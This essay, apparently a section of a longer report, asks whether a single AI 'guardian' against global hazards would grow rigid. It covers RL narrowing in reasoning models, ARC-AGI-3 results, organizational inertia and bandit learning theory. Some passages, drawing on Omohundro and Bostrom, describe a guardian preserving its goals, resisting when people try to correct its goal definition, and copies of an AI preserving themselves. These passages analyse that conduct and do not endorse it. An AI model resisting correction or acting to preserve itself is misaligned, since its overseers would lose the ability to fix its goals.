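Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. On the problem sets that Yue and colleagues compared in detail, the base model could already solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

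Part of the explanation is that training learns nothing from a problem the model always fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe how this happens in a widely used method that samples a group of attempts and compares each one with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / spread of rewards in the group

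Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. In practice, the method adds a tiny number to the spread to avoid dividing by zero. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero, so the average and the advantages are also zero and the problem has no effect on the model. With eight attempts per group and a 1 per cent chance of success on each, this happens 92 per cent of the time.

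The model becomes more likely to produce solutions that already earn rewards, and some rare solutions may disappear. Once the model stops producing them, it gets no further results that could restore them, as in the hot stove effect.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k overstates the ability of base models, because they can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. They counted a solution only if its answer was right and another AI model judged its reasoning to be correct. On this stricter measure, the trained model outperformed the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

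Lucky guesses are a real concern in mathematics, where the answer may be a single number. They are less likely to explain the results in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests, and Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there. They also read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them at least one solution was properly reasoned. Such checks covered only a few dozen problems, so they do not rule out lucky guesses in mathematics more generally.

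Later results suggest that the narrowing is real but modest. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models problem by problem, often with thousands of attempts at each. One small model had been through unusually long reinforcement learning designed to keep it exploring. It could still solve 2,388 problems that its base model had solved, but it had lost 175, about 7 per cent of the base model's total, and gained 48. Two larger models, with 14 billion parameters each, lost about 1 per cent.

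The gains in reliability were often much larger. On one kind of puzzle, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, although both the original and the trained model solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

Training in one field can even help in another. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their base models on physics and mathematics. Developers had trained these models mainly on competition mathematics, with little or no physics. Yet in all 16 cases where the base model had enough room to finish its answers, training still made it more reliable on physics, by about 3 percentage points on average.

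Few of the trained models' successes were on problems the base model could not solve. Yang found 144 physics results where the trained model had succeeded and the base model had failed eight times, but only about five held up on closer checking.

Reinforcement learning extends the range of problems a model can solve only under certain conditions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports real gains when earlier training had covered a task only lightly and the new problems were at the edge of the model's ability. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found that small models could have all the skills a problem needed and still not learn to combine them if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start learning.

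Cai and colleagues turned this into a method. In each of three rounds, they found problems a model could barely solve or just failed to solve, gave it worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method needs a teacher who can already solve the problem, and a guardian facing a novel hazard might not have one.

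Training on tasks with many steps may also widen a model's range. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested models on 100 questions that each required two searches, the second depending on what the first had found. With 64 attempts at each question, the base model answered 77 and the trained model 81. A model trained to imitate expert solutions answered only 73, although imitation maintained or widened a different model's range in Wu and colleagues' mathematics tests. Both four-question differences from the base model may be due to chance.

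*KARL* (2026), a paper on an AI search system, reported a larger gain. Its trained model did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts may be too few to show everything the base model can do, since Yue and colleagues' base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up with the trained ones.

To find out where such gains come from, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, put a base model and a trained model in the same position partway through a task and compared their next steps. The trained model chose better in only 46.8 per cent of positions in a programming task and 42.8 per cent in a frozen-lake crossing game. After a deliberate mistake, it chose better in 67.3 and 65.7 per cent of positions, respectively.

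Training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer steps, its advantage over the base model shrank, and on some tasks it did worse. This suggests that a guardian trained this way might cope well with a slow famine, which leaves time to correct mistakes, but that the training might help little in a disaster that allows only one attempt.

Narrowing is most like the case of the guardian that has a remedy but does not change course. A narrowed model may still be able to produce unusual solutions, although it rarely does. The comparison is imperfect because the guardian has considered the alternative and still keeps its resources in the blight programme, whereas the model may never generate an alternative.

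Narrowing would matter more to a guardian that could check its ideas safely. If it could test 256 additives on the phosphate crystal in a laboratory, it would need only one that worked, so a wide range of ideas would be more useful than a good first guess. If it had to choose one additive for the world's farmland without testing it, reliability would matter more, and reinforcement learning might help.

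### Adapting without changing any weights

A model can still adapt during a task even if its weights are frozen or it has lost plasticity. It can try something, write down the result, and use its notes to decide what to do next.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests the ability to handle new problems. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best early score among leading AI models, at 0.50 per cent, according to the trade publication R&D World.

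By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It earned that score with the foundation's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. With another harness, which also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records, Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

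The choice of harness also made a large difference to an earlier model. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and condensing records tripled its scores. An AI system may therefore look unable to adapt only because it can't keep track of what it has learned.

Astra's notes show how it adapted. It described each game as a set of logical rules and invented a compact notation for object positions and planned moves. In a separate trial where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze. When it met guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs for those too and checked its predictions against what happened. In the harness that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

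These results are strong evidence that a system can be trained for a long time on known problems and still learn about new ones. Astra had been trained extensively, yet it worked out unfamiliar rules with less trial and error than most people needed.

The games are simpler than the hazards a guardian would face. ARC Prize describes them as tightly bounded, with fixed goals and rules that involve no chance, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. A player can learn what a control does by pressing it once, whereas a trial of a soil additive takes a season, and bad weather can hide the result. The games also rely only on basic concepts that people already have, while the danger from the phosphate crystal depends on a chemical process that nobody has seen before. Because ARC Prize has made some of the games public, developers can also train their models on similar ones.

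ARC-AGI-3 mainly measures whether an AI system can learn to respond to something unfamiliar. It is a much weaker test of whether a system can recognize a new hazard, because the player knows that a new game has begun, whereas the guardian would have to notice the crystal among thousands of ordinary reports of poor harvests. It also doesn't test whether a system will change course, since a player doesn't have to take resources away from a programme that has worked for forty years.

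## Which causes of organizational rigidity would apply to a single guardian?

An AI system that learns well could still be hard to change. People might choose it for its consistency, build their own institutions around it, and insist on long tests before accepting a new version. Restated for a guardian, Hannan and Freeman's argument about organizations has three premises:

1. People choose a guardian, and keep it, because it is reliable and can account for its actions.
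2. To be reliable and accountable, it has to work in nearly the same way from day to day.
3. A system that works in nearly the same way from day to day is hard to change on purpose.

Each of these points is an inference from organizations. The nearest published claim is in *The Brittle Superintelligence*, an essay on a personal website, which argues that any system pursuing a goal for long enough in an uncertain world falls into a trap. The essay relies on Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which successful paradigms (shared frameworks of theory and method) become rigid and eventually shatter. But Kuhn, like Hannan and Freeman, was describing groups of people, and some causes of rigidity may disappear when a machine takes the group's place.

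### Selection before deployment and after it

People would probably choose a guardian for its reliability, which could favour fixed procedures. Suppose developers have 100 candidates, of which 50 follow a set procedure and 50 improvise. On exercises with known hazards, the procedural candidates pass 99 per cent of the time and the improvisers 95 per cent. The developers discard any candidate that fails once. After 20 exercises, about 41 procedural candidates and 18 improvisers remain. After 100, about 18 procedural candidates and probably no improvisers remain.

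Longer testing on known hazards therefore has much the same effect as more years of firms closing. This testing does harm only if the improvisers would have coped better with novel hazards and the developers left such hazards out of the exercises.

*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) states the selection argument as a theorem that the median level of inertia in a closed population of organizations rises over time. A sole guardian in service is a population of one, so the median is its own inertia. Selection can't raise it, because there are no flexible competitors to die out and leave more rigid ones behind. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a guardian to become more rigid during its service.

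However, a population also adapts by replacing members that fail, which a single guardian cannot do. Suppose each organization in a population has a 5 per cent chance of being able to handle a certain new hazard. If there are 100 organizations and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one can handle it is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single guardian.

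How much this matters depends on the hazard. If one guardian in a hundred discovered the additive that dissolves the phosphate crystal, it could tell the other 99. But an engineered virus might escape from the region with the worst protection and then spread everywhere. With a hundred regional guardians, a failure by any one of them could release the virus, so a single good guardian might be safer.

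In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether global governance is more like an open field of competition, which keeps innovating, or like single firms, empires, software and legal systems, which tend to decay. His *Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that stronger governance would let societies function with much less competition, so those with harmful goals would decline faster and those with good goals would improve faster. He expects this variation to be useful in the long run, though perhaps after a painful transition. But that benefit depends on having several societies to compare, and a world with one guardian would produce only one result.

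In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives a reason to think that a guardian could manage without competitors. He points out that rivals put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting, while an AI that examined and improved itself would look for every weakness that anyone might exploit and remove those that were easy enough to fix.

The weaknesses he means are mostly inconsistencies. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea could pay a little for each exchange and end up with its original drink and less money. A guardian without inconsistencies could still classify reports of the crystal as drought, because a false belief about soil is not an inconsistency. Self-examination would therefore replace only part of what competition does.

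Selection might also operate inside the guardian. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) describes economic institutions in which selection works at several levels at once. If a guardian divided its computing power among its own programmes according to their results, those programmes would form a small population under selection. The blight programme would grow with each success, while a soil chemistry programme with no hazard to fight would shrink. The same process could help if it let the guardian close a failed programme without failing itself. The outcome would depend largely on how the guardian scored programmes that had not yet faced a hazard.

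### Does a reliable guardian have to stay the same?

Human organizations need stable routines partly because people forget, leave, and have to know what their colleagues will do. Developers can copy software exactly, so new copies need no training. A guardian could also get reliable results by varying its actions, as the airline dispatchers in the earlier example did. It would therefore have little need for a fixed structure just to be reliable.

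Accountability gives the guardian a stronger reason to keep its methods. Its overseers could not follow every decision of a system far more capable than they are, so they would have to rely on tests and on its record. Both are evidence about the version that produced them, so when the guardian changes its methods, some of that evidence no longer applies and the overseers have to collect more.

Collecting the evidence can take a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 exercises, overseers need about 3,000 exercises without a failure, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. If each exercise takes a day and they can run ten at once, testing takes 300 days. To show that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 exercises, which would take 82 years at the same pace.

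With 10,000 simulators, the longer set of tests would take only a month. Overseers could also save time by inspecting how the system works, or by testing only what had changed. But a simulator needs correct facts about the hazard. Nobody could have correctly simulated the second lithium isotope at Castle Bravo before knowing what it did, and the first simulations of the phosphate crystal might contain similar mistakes.

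Verification would also affect which changes the guardian made. Overseers might approve a small adjustment to its quarantine rules after a week, but demand the full set of tests for an entirely new way of treating soil. The guardian could then make hundreds of small changes a year and hardly any large ones, even if it judged the large ones better.

This would be rigidity in the whole system, including the overseers, and it might be justified, because a flawed new version of such a powerful AI could do more damage than the hazard it was meant to stop. Unlike the British agencies described earlier, which neglected work they agreed was necessary, these overseers would be doing their job.

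### What would keep the old structure in place?

In firms and agencies, much of the resistance to change comes from people whose pay and standing depend on existing roles. A guardian draws no salary, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns against assuming that artificial minds have human motives such as concern for reputation or loyalty to a group. Eric Drexler makes a related criticism in *The Resource Frame*. He thinks people picture advanced AI as a single creature that preserves itself and resists constraints because living things are the only intelligent systems they have known. Expecting a guardian to resist change to protect its own position could be the same mistake.

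The people around the guardian would still have careers to protect. If 5,000 inspectors certified its work on crop blight, they would have reason to oppose a soil programme that did not need them, and so would the companies that supplied the blight laboratories.

Coalitions could also form inside a guardian made up of many agents. Omohundro remarks that when an agent has many components, its irrational behaviour often comes from conflict between parts that are each behaving rationally. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes one way this could happen even among copies of a single system, which will usually want to preserve themselves because each is more certain of its own commitment to the shared goal than of the others'. An agent in charge of the blight programme might therefore hold on to its laboratories without any selfish motive, because it trusted itself to use them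 well more than it trusted the agent for soil.

Such a guardian might equally have no departments to defend. Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might swap memories, download skills and redesign their own minds, so that a population of them would be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. If the agents could also verify one another's goals, they would have no reason to distrust each other. Nobody has built such a system, so it is unclear which description would fit.

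Past investment matters less to a good reasoner than to many managers, because money already spent gives it no reason to continue a programme. However, the laboratories and aircraft the guardian bought still work. If the blight programme costs $1 billion a year to run, and a soil programme would cost $5 billion before it produced anything, the guardian has a reason to favour the blight programme for a while. This would be a mistake only if the guardian compared the costs over too short a period, as in the competency trap.

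Other institutions' dependence on the guardian could be a greater obstacle. After forty years of protection, health ministries might have closed their own forecasting offices, and insurers might have written the guardian's categories of hazard into their contracts. Treaties would set out what it was allowed to do. If the guardian reorganized its categories, all these institutions would have to adjust. Hannan and colleagues described cascades of change within a single organization, but this cascade would spread through institutions in much of the world. Even if the guardian could rewrite its own software overnight, changing the laws of 190 countries that quickly would require overriding their governments.

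A single guardian's mandate would be especially hard to change. Governments that had agreed to let an AI quarantine infected farms might not agree to let it spread a chemical over healthy ones. Hannan and Freeman similarly argue that an organization's claim on outside support depends on its core features.

Reorganizing should be much safer for software than for a firm. A firm has to give up its old routines before the new ones work well, but developers can keep the old guardian running, test a changed copy beside it, and return to the old version if the new one fails. In the earlier example of an organization that looks five years ahead, if trials on a copy removed nine-tenths of the extra risk of starting again, the background death rate that justifies reorganizing would fall from about 0.07 to about 0.023, barely above the 0.02 that the new structure offers. That would remove most of the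 reason for caution, provided the trials revealed the new version's faults.

### Fixed goals and fixed methods

Hannan and Freeman list both an organization's stated goals and its core technology as features that rarely change. In an AI, one could change much more easily than the other.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI will try to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence. For the same reason, he argues, it will try to keep its goals as they are. Suppose an AI that aims to prevent famine considers switching to a goal of maximizing wheat exports. Its later versions would ship wheat out of starving regions. That outcome is terrible by the AI's current goal, so it rejects the change, even if it has no attachment to tradition. The paper's abstract describes such drives as tendencies that will be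 present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

Bostrom makes the same argument but limits it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. He expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns. For a guardian that aims to prevent famine, quarantine is a subgoal, so the wish to protect its final goal would not by itself explain why it kept relying on quarantine.

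Both writers allow exceptions in which an agent would alter its final goals. In one, the agent has a reason to delete part of a goal because storing it takes more resources than that part is likely to be worth. A guardian might then delete the parts of its goal that apply only to unfamiliar hazards, because those seemed least likely to matter. Omohundro considers this exception unlikely in practice, since the goal would have to take up a significant amount of storage.

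An AI might keep its goals for a very long time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that with AGI, it would be technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, and that institutions run by AGI could competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

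Their case for preservation relies on digital error correction. In the simplest version, a computer keeps three copies of a file and regularly resets each bit (a 0 or a 1) to the value that most copies have. If a bit in any one copy has a 1 in a million chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that it goes wrong in at least two copies is about 3 in a trillion. More copies reduce the risk further.

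The argument is only about what could be done. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point in his series of essays on why this could be humanity's most important century. He describes his main treatment of it as hand-wavy and says it had no in-depth technical report behind it, only informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*.

Fixed goals are compatible with adaptable methods, and if Finnveden and colleagues are right, lasting goals require them. No institution could competently prevent famine for a million years with the farming methods of its first century. A guardian that kept using quarantine while the crystal spread would be failing by its own standard.

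The separation between goals and methods fails if a system does not store its goals and skills separately. Today's neural networks have no file that contains only their goals, and the same training that gives them new skills can also change their goals. Omohundro expects an AI to study itself in detail before modifying itself, because even a subtle change to its goals could spoil its entire future. If a guardian could not tell whether learning soil chemistry would also alter its goals, its caution about changing its goals would make it cautious about learning new methods too.

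Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme safeguard of preventing all reasoning that could plausibly make values drift. They accept that this would halt progress in philosophy. It could also slow the response to new hazards, because people often have to settle philosophical questions before deciding how to use a new technology safely.

Goertzel proposes strong inhibitions against self-modification, but Omohundro doubts they would hold. An AI with a revulsion against changing its own code could build another AI without the revulsion, or run new software on top of the old and change only that. If the inhibitions hold, the guardian will be as limited as Goertzel intended, but Omohundro's argument implies that they will fail when its goals give it the strongest reasons to change. His argument is about ideal agents, and how far it applies to real systems is uncertain.

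A hazard can also give people reason to doubt the goal's definitions. Suppose a guardian's makers tell it to prevent the devastation of civilization and use Bostrom's measure, which covers only mass deaths and long collapses in global GDP. A company then sells a brain implant that keeps people contented. Over several generations, its users stop having children and leave every important decision to software. Nobody dies early and GDP keeps rising, so there is no devastation by Bostrom's measure, although many people would say that humanity is disappearing.

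Bostrom wrote the definition to make a hypothesis precise, not to instruct an AI, but any written definition could face such a case. Better methods would not help, because people would be disagreeing about what the guardian should protect. If they tried to correct the definition, a guardian that protected its goals from change might resist, because by its current definition they would be asking it to pursue a different goal.

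The makers could reduce this danger by giving the guardian a goal about its own goals, which Bostrom recognizes as a reason for an agent to change them. For example, it might aim to protect whatever people would value after careful thought. It would then have a reason to listen when they corrected it, because the correction would be new information about what to protect. But it would still have to decide whose careful thought to consult, and it could become rigid about that choice.

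### Could a superintelligence outpace every hazard?

Structural inertia depends on how fast an organization can change compared with its environment. A guardian that can redesign its methods in an afternoon is not inert against a crystal that takes ten years to ruin the world's harvests, even if it has used the same methods for forty years. Britain failed to build large-scale contact tracing in more than fifteen years after SARS, but a superintelligence might plan such a system in minutes. If it could reorganize faster than any hazard developed, structural inertia would not apply to it.

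This objection deserves a lot of weight, because much of the slowness of organizations comes from retraining and persuading people. But the hazards may speed up too. If AI makes the guardian a hundred times faster and also helps other people invent dangerous technologies a hundred times faster, the guardian gains no advantage over those technologies. Natural processes would not speed up, since wind would carry dust no faster than before. The objection is therefore most convincing for natural hazards and slow-spreading accidents, and least convincing for weapons that other AI systems help to design.

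The slowest part of a response also limits how much faster thinking can help. Suppose a human agency takes 100 weeks to adopt a new method:

| Stage | Human agency | Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and design | 60 weeks | 10 hours |
| Field trials | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Approval by overseers | 20 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Total | 100 weeks | About 40 weeks |

The guardian thinks a thousand times faster than the agency it replaced but finishes only two and a half times sooner. If hazards now develop five times faster, the guardian is twice as inert relative to them as the agency was. Making it more intelligent would hardly help unless it also found a way to shorten the other stages.

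A superintelligence might shorten the delay by designing better trials, running many at once, or predicting their results well enough to skip some. It could also write clearer explanations for the overseers. But a trial on wheat may need a whole growing season. The overseers could save 20 weeks by giving up their right of approval, but that would make the guardian less accountable, and its accountability was one of the reasons for trusting it.

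Reorganizing quickly also helps only after the guardian has noticed the hazard. If it classifies reports of the crystal as drought for eight years and then reorganizes in an afternoon, its response has still taken eight years.

### Opponents who study the guardian

Unlike a mineral, a terrorist group or a hostile AI might choose its methods according to what the guardian is watching. Suppose there are ten ways to obtain a dangerous pathogen and the guardian can monitor nine of them at a time. It catches 90 per cent of the criminals who choose a way at random, but an opponent who has studied its habits uses the unmonitored way and escapes detection. The guardian cannot learn about this gap from its success against careless criminals.

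The guardian could choose at random each week which nine to monitor. It would then catch even a well-informed opponent 90 per cent of the time. The procedure for choosing would stay the same, so overseers could still test it and hold the guardian to account. But random choice would not help against an eleventh way that wasn't on the list, so opponents would have a reason to look for one, as criminals do when they redesign malware to escape a classifier.

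Accountability can make it easier for opponents to find an attack that works. If overseers publish the guardian's procedures and test results, opponents can read them too. An opponent who stole a copy of the guardian could also practise against it in private until an attack worked, which nobody can do with a government ministry.

Opponents could also make the guardian more adaptable. It could learn from each of a series of small thefts, which would put some of the same pressure on it that competitors put on firms. But this works only if the world survives the opponents' early successes, and the guardian would learn more about thieves than about minerals.

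Opponents might even give a guardian a reason to make itself rigid. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an AI could add a desire for retribution to its goals, even where retribution would set back its other goals, and then show this change to potential attackers. The threat would deter them only if they believed that the AI would not abandon it. A guardian that had bound itself like this could do great harm if it mistook an unfamiliar accident for an attack, because it could no longer choose to hold back.

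### The causes compared

The verdicts below are for a single guardian with good goals and no competitors. They are inferences, because nobody has observed such a system.

| Cause of rigidity | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for consistency before deployment | Carries over | Developers would reject candidates that failed tests on known hazards |
| Selection among competitors after deployment | Absent | No rival dies or takes over, so replacement cannot correct a rigid guardian either |
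| Selection among the guardian's own programmes | Unknown | It could favour old successes or remove failed methods |
| Retraining staff and persuading them | Absent | Developers can copy and replace software |
| Career interests | Weakened | The guardian has no career, but its overseers and suppliers do |
| Internal coalitions | Unknown | They could form if it consisted of agents that did not fully trust one another |
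| Past investment | Weakened | A good reasoner ignores money already spent, but existing equipment still makes old methods cheaper |
| Dependence of other institutions | Carries over | Laws, contracts and ministries would have to change with it |
| Cost of verifying a changed version | Carries over | Earlier tests and results are weaker evidence about a new version |
| Danger during reorganization | Weakened | Developers can test a copy and keep the old version running |
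| Protection of its own goals | Unknown | It would restrict methods if the system could not separate them from its goals, or if a hazard called its definitions into question |
| Reorganizing more slowly than hazards develop | Unknown | AI could speed up both, while trials and approval might remain slow |
| Predictability to opponents | Carries over | They can study fixed methods and look for gaps |

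## Would foresight be enough to avoid the trap?

A guardian with foresight would avoid the simplest competency trap, in which an organization compares only current payoffs. It could still give up on a good method after a poor start, because it can look ahead without knowing which methods will improve. A guardian would also find learning harder than a firm does, because it gets little feedback when it succeeds and none after a complete failure.

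### Accepting early losses

An agent that knows a method will improve with practice can add up all the future payoffs and accept the early losses. *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) uses a simple version of this choice. One option always pays 1 per period. The other pays nothing until the agent has practised it for θ periods, after which

payoff = α × (periods of practice − θ)

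Suppose θ is 4 and α is 1. Over T periods, the second option yields a total of (T − 4)²/2 and the steady one yields T. The totals are equal after 8 periods, but after 20 the second option has yielded 128 and the steady one 20. An agent that compares only current payoffs never starts practising, while one that looks 20 periods ahead starts immediately. Similarly, an organization that had mastered method A in the earlier example would switch to B if it expected to use it more than ten times.

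This works only if the agent knows θ. Otherwise, after four periods with no results, it can't tell whether success is one period away or forty, or whether it will ever come.

### The bandit problem

Mathematicians study such choices as bandit problems, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different unknown rates. Each pull may win money and also gives evidence about that machine's rate. Bergemann and Välimäki, in *Bandit Problems*, describe the agent as trying to make the best decisions while improving its information. A doctor choosing between two drugs has the same problem. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) reviews how the theory could help doctors treat patients well during a trial as well as after it.

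John Gittins and his colleague D. M. Jones published a solution in 1974. It gives each option a score, now called the Gittins index. *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning* (2021) defines the index by comparing a single project with the choice to retire on a fixed reward. In plain terms, the agent does the following:

1. Take one option and ignore the others.
2. Imagine a guaranteed payment per period, which the agent can accept for good either now or later.
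3. Find the payment that would make the agent indifferent between accepting it now and trying the option first. That payment is the option's index.
4. Do this for every option, use the one with the highest index, and update its index after each result.

For example, suppose an untried method pays either 10 in every period or nothing, with equal probability, and one use reveals which. The agent values each period's payoff 10 per cent less than the previous period's. A guaranteed payment of M forever is then worth 10M. Trying the method gives a one-in-two chance of 10 forever, which is worth 100, and a one-in-two chance of getting nothing now and M from the next period on, which is worth 9M. The two choices are equal when

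10M = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 9M,

which gives an M of about 9.1. The method pays only 5 on average, but the agent should try it in preference to anything that reliably pays less than 9.1. If the method fails, the agent loses one period's payoff, and if it works, the agent benefits in every later period. A less patient agent, which valued each period half as much as the one before, would give the same method an index of only 6.7.

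Foresight therefore gives an agent a good reason to explore. The index also covers options that improve or decline with use, but only if they stay the same while unused. The phosphate crystal would keep spreading while the guardian worked on blight, and in such cases choosing the option with the highest index is not always optimal.

The calculation also requires probabilities that the agent may not trust. *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (Cohen and Treetanthiploet, 2019) extends the index to agents averse to this uncertainty, and shows with a numerical example that the aversion interacts with their willingness to explore. In the earlier example, if an agent pessimistically put the chance of success at 30 per cent instead of 50, the index would fall from 9.1 to 8.1. A guardian that was cautious about its own estimates might therefore explore less.

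### Why an optimal learner can settle for the worse option

An agent that follows the best possible strategy can still abandon the better option and never return to it. Michael Rothschild showed this in 1974 for a shopkeeper who does not know how many customers will buy at each of several prices. The shopkeeper experiments for a while and may then settle permanently on a less profitable price.

Suppose a familiar method works 60 per cent of the time. A new one works either 75 or 25 per cent of the time, with equal probability. If the agent discounts each period by 10 per cent, its best strategy is to try the new method and give up as soon as failures outnumber successes. When the new method is the better one, failures will outnumber successes at some point in a third of cases, and the agent will then go back to the familiar method for good.

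Patience reduces the problem. An agent that discounts the future by only 1 per cent should wait until failures outnumber successes by three before rejecting a method, and it will wrongly reject the better method in only 1 case in 27. A guardian responsible for centuries would presumably discount very little, so it should seldom make this mistake with methods it can try many times without losing much.

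Kudinova (2023) found in *Exploration, Exploitation, Amelioration* that agents may get stuck even when they can invest in turning a bad option into a good one while still learning whether it is good or bad.

Real AI systems may also fall short of the best strategy. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave three language models, all since superseded, a choice between two options that each gave a reward about a quarter of the time. The models nearly always picked the first option, X, on their first turn, and early wins made them more likely to stay with it. With the settings that made its answers least random, Gemini 2.5 chose X 61 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points, compared with 49 per cent and 18 points for people. This wide spread suggests that in many runs the model chose the same option almost every time.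 The models lost nothing by this because the options were equally good, but they would have missed rewards if the neglected option had improved.

### The bias against late bloomers

The strongest challenge to the idea that foresight is enough is *Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020). It shows that even a rational learner that looks ahead and balances exploration and exploitation optimally falls into the trap. Such a learner comes to prefer options that start well and decline over options of equal expected value that start badly and improve. March and his co-authors had earlier attributed the trap to short-sightedness or too little exploration.

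In an article for Warwick Business School, Denrell describes thousands of simulations with learning algorithms that considered the long term and explored a great deal. An option could start badly and improve, start well and decline, stay good throughout, or stay bad throughout. Even an algorithm that allowed for improvement after a poor start fell into the trap.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. A learner has ten uses to divide between a familiar method and a new one. The familiar method yields 5 per use. The new method follows one of the four paths below, each equally likely. The learner knows the paths and their probabilities, but not which path the new method follows.

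| Path of the new method | Uses 1–5 | Uses 6–10 | Total from ten uses | Times the learner uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | 2 each | 8 each | 50 | 1 |
| Declines | 8 each | 2 each | 50 | 6 |
| Always good | 8 each | 8 each | 80 | 10 |
| Always bad | 2 each | 2 each | 20 | 1 |

The learner's best strategy is to try the new method and drop it if the first payoff is 2. If it continued, it would get 2 instead of the familiar method's 5 four more times, losing 12 in total for an even chance of improvement. If the first payoff is 8, the learner continues until the payoff falls. It therefore uses the declining method six times and the improving one only once, although ten uses of either would yield the same total.

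The learner takes future gains into account, but it gives up because a method that improves late looks the same at first as one that never improves. If it knew after the first bad result that the method would improve, it would carry on, because it would lose 12 over the next four uses and gain 15 over the last five.

Denrell and Le Mens attribute the bias to learners correcting overestimates more reliably than underestimates, as in the hot stove effect. A learner that gets 8 at first expects the new method to yield 65 over ten uses, and if the yield declines, the learner finds out at the sixth use. A learner that gets 2 at first expects a total of 35 and stops using the method, so it never finds out whether the total would have been 50.

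Knowing about this bias would not help the learner. *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) proves that people who choose what to sample partly for its payoff can make systematic errors of judgment, even if they process their information perfectly and know how they got it. In the example, the estimate of 35 is right on average, since half the methods that start badly would yield 50 and the other half 20. If the learner raised the estimate to allow for methods that improve later, it would overrate methods that start badly, on average.

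By the usual standard, the learner has made no error. Its strategy yields an average of 59 across its uses of both methods. Persisting through five bad results every time would let it discover the late bloomers, but would lower its average yield by 3 points, to 56. Denrell calls the result a rational "competency trap", and in the Warwick article he concludes that this is "one trap no firm should try to avoid". He argues that only people with an irrational belief in persistence would escape it, and that most of them would lose heavily by sticking with methods that stay bad.

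His advice to firms goes further than his result supports, because the best strategy depends on how long the learner expects to benefit. In the example, if the learner had 15 uses instead of 10, and the change still came after the fifth, persisting would be worthwhile. The article's main example, Kodak, also fits poorly. Denrell suggests that Kodak may have lacked the evidence to invest more in digital cameras, but he also reports that the company studied the technology in 1981, concluded that it had ten years to prepare, and was about right. Kodak seems to have known what was coming, so its failure to prepare needs another explanation.

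A guardian has reason to persist longer than most firms with a method that starts badly, because it has more time and all of humanity would benefit from what it learns. But if it were considering a thousand new soil treatments, it could not persist with all of them, and it would rightly abandon some that would have worked.

### When prevention removes the evidence

The learners above always see the results of their actions, but a guardian that acts to prevent a disaster often can't tell whether one would have happened otherwise.

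Suppose a guardian quarantines every shipment of grain that sets off a certain alarm. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that these shipments carry a dangerous fungus and a 50 per cent chance that the alarm is faulty. If the quarantine works perfectly, no outbreak follows in either case. So after forty years without an outbreak, the guardian should still think there is a 50 per cent chance that the shipments carry the fungus.

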